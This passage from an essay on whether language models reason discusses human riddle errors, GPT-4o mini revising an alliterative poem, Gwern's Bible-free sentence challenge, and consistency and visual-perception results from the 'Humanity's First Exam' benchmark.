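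Some experimental evidence supports the human side of this. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people and LLMs on everyday questions, such as where Chicago is relative to Ali if Ali faces Chicago and then turns right (on Ali's left). To check whether people's errors were just lapses of attention, the researchers tested another 70 people and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. Their first and second answers were moderately consistent, though this varied with the type of question, so some of the errors were more than random slips.

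People also fall for altered riddles, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. This weakens the argument that a model can't reason because it fell for one. It doesn't show that the models do reason, since people and models could make the same mistake for different reasons.

### The s-word poem again

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, indexes experiments with AI poetry under the tag *‘GPT-4 poetry’*. In one entry, GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, solves the s-word poem. The transcript, *Lofty Haircut Poem* (2024), shows that the model took three tries.

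The first poem had 41 words, excluding the title, and 12 of them did not start with s. Eight were small grammatical words such as "and" and "from", and the other four were rhymes at the ends of lines. GPT-4 made the same two kinds of mistake in Coagulopath's test. The user replied that not every word started with s. The second poem had 32 words and only two mistakes, "grown" and "bite", both at the ends of lines. After another reminder, the model changed these to "sown" and "sight" and made one more change to keep the rhyme. Every word in the third poem starts with s.

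The result is only a partial success, because the poem contains no obvious love or retribution. But it supports the idea that Coagulopath's models mainly lacked a chance to revise. The user never said which words were wrong, so the model had to find them itself.

The user had also told the model to start each reply by writing "thinking" twenty times. The theory behind this, labelled "spare tokens" in Gwern's index, is that every extra token gives the model a little more computation before it writes a line. That may be right, but the first poem also followed the twenty repetitions and still had 12 mistakes, so the corrections seem to have mattered more. To separate the two effects, someone would need to run the same conversation many times with and without the filler.

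### Sentences that couldn't be in the Bible

Gwern's own *LLM Challenge* is closer to a proper retest, since it covers models from 2024 up to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The task is to write a sentence using only words that appear in no translation of the Bible. Kirill Igumenshchev, who proposed a version of the task, had reported that o1, GPT-4o and two other leading models failed. The solution is to use words for things unknown in biblical times.

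With some prompting, the models of late 2024 could produce sentences like "Microprocessors overclocked motherboards wirelessly," but they often failed. Some answers were strings of technical nouns, because the rule forbids words like "the" and "because". Others used an ordinary word with the justification that its modern sense was allowed, such as "mining" for cryptocurrency.

Later models did much better. Gwern lists three valid sentences from GPT-6 Astra, including "Microbiologists centrifuge bacteriophages", and no bad ones. But Gwern chose which samples to print, so these lists don't give success rates.

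The most interesting result is that GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, handled the task much more easily than o3, a powerful reasoning model. Gwern concludes that the task may depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, because the hard part is thinking of enough suitable words, and checking them is fairly easy. It is similarly unclear whether Coagulopath's question about "Elvis" tested knowledge or reasoning.

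Hand-marking causes problems here as well. Some models avoided the Bible by inventing words, and Gwern listed one such sentence from o3-pro as valid but similar ones from GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro as bad. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro both produced the sentence "Myeloperoxidase chlorinates tyrosines," possibly because the two models are closely related or because the later one had trained on Gwern's page.

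### Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026, AI had contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, asked whether models this capable still fail at things that almost anyone can do. Their exam has 544 questions, some with pictures, in groups of four close variants. They chose questions that are easy to explain and answer, and that it would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

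Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

This drop looks dramatic, but rare and unrelated slips would produce something similar. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers right with probability

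$$0.97^4 \approx 0.89,$$

and a stricter requirement would lower that further. So the drop doesn't require any special weakness to explain it. It does matter in practice, since anyone who relies on a model for many small tasks will run into the slips.

The same five models got at least one right answer in every group when they had four chances. Keeping the best of several answers, as Coagulopath did in June 2023, could therefore hide these failures completely. Even a tester who asks each question only once would often miss them. Coagulopath's comparison had 23 contests, and a model with 97% accuracy would answer 23 questions without a failure about half the time.

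Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of the questions, which should help to keep the rest out of later models' training text.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models showed the same weakness on a harder test in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), which included tasks such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 problems, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Three people averaged 96%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the best score may now be higher.

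Extra reasoning helped much less with the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam than with the text questions. That makes sense if the model makes the error when it first processes the picture, because writing out more steps won't reveal a mug that it missed.
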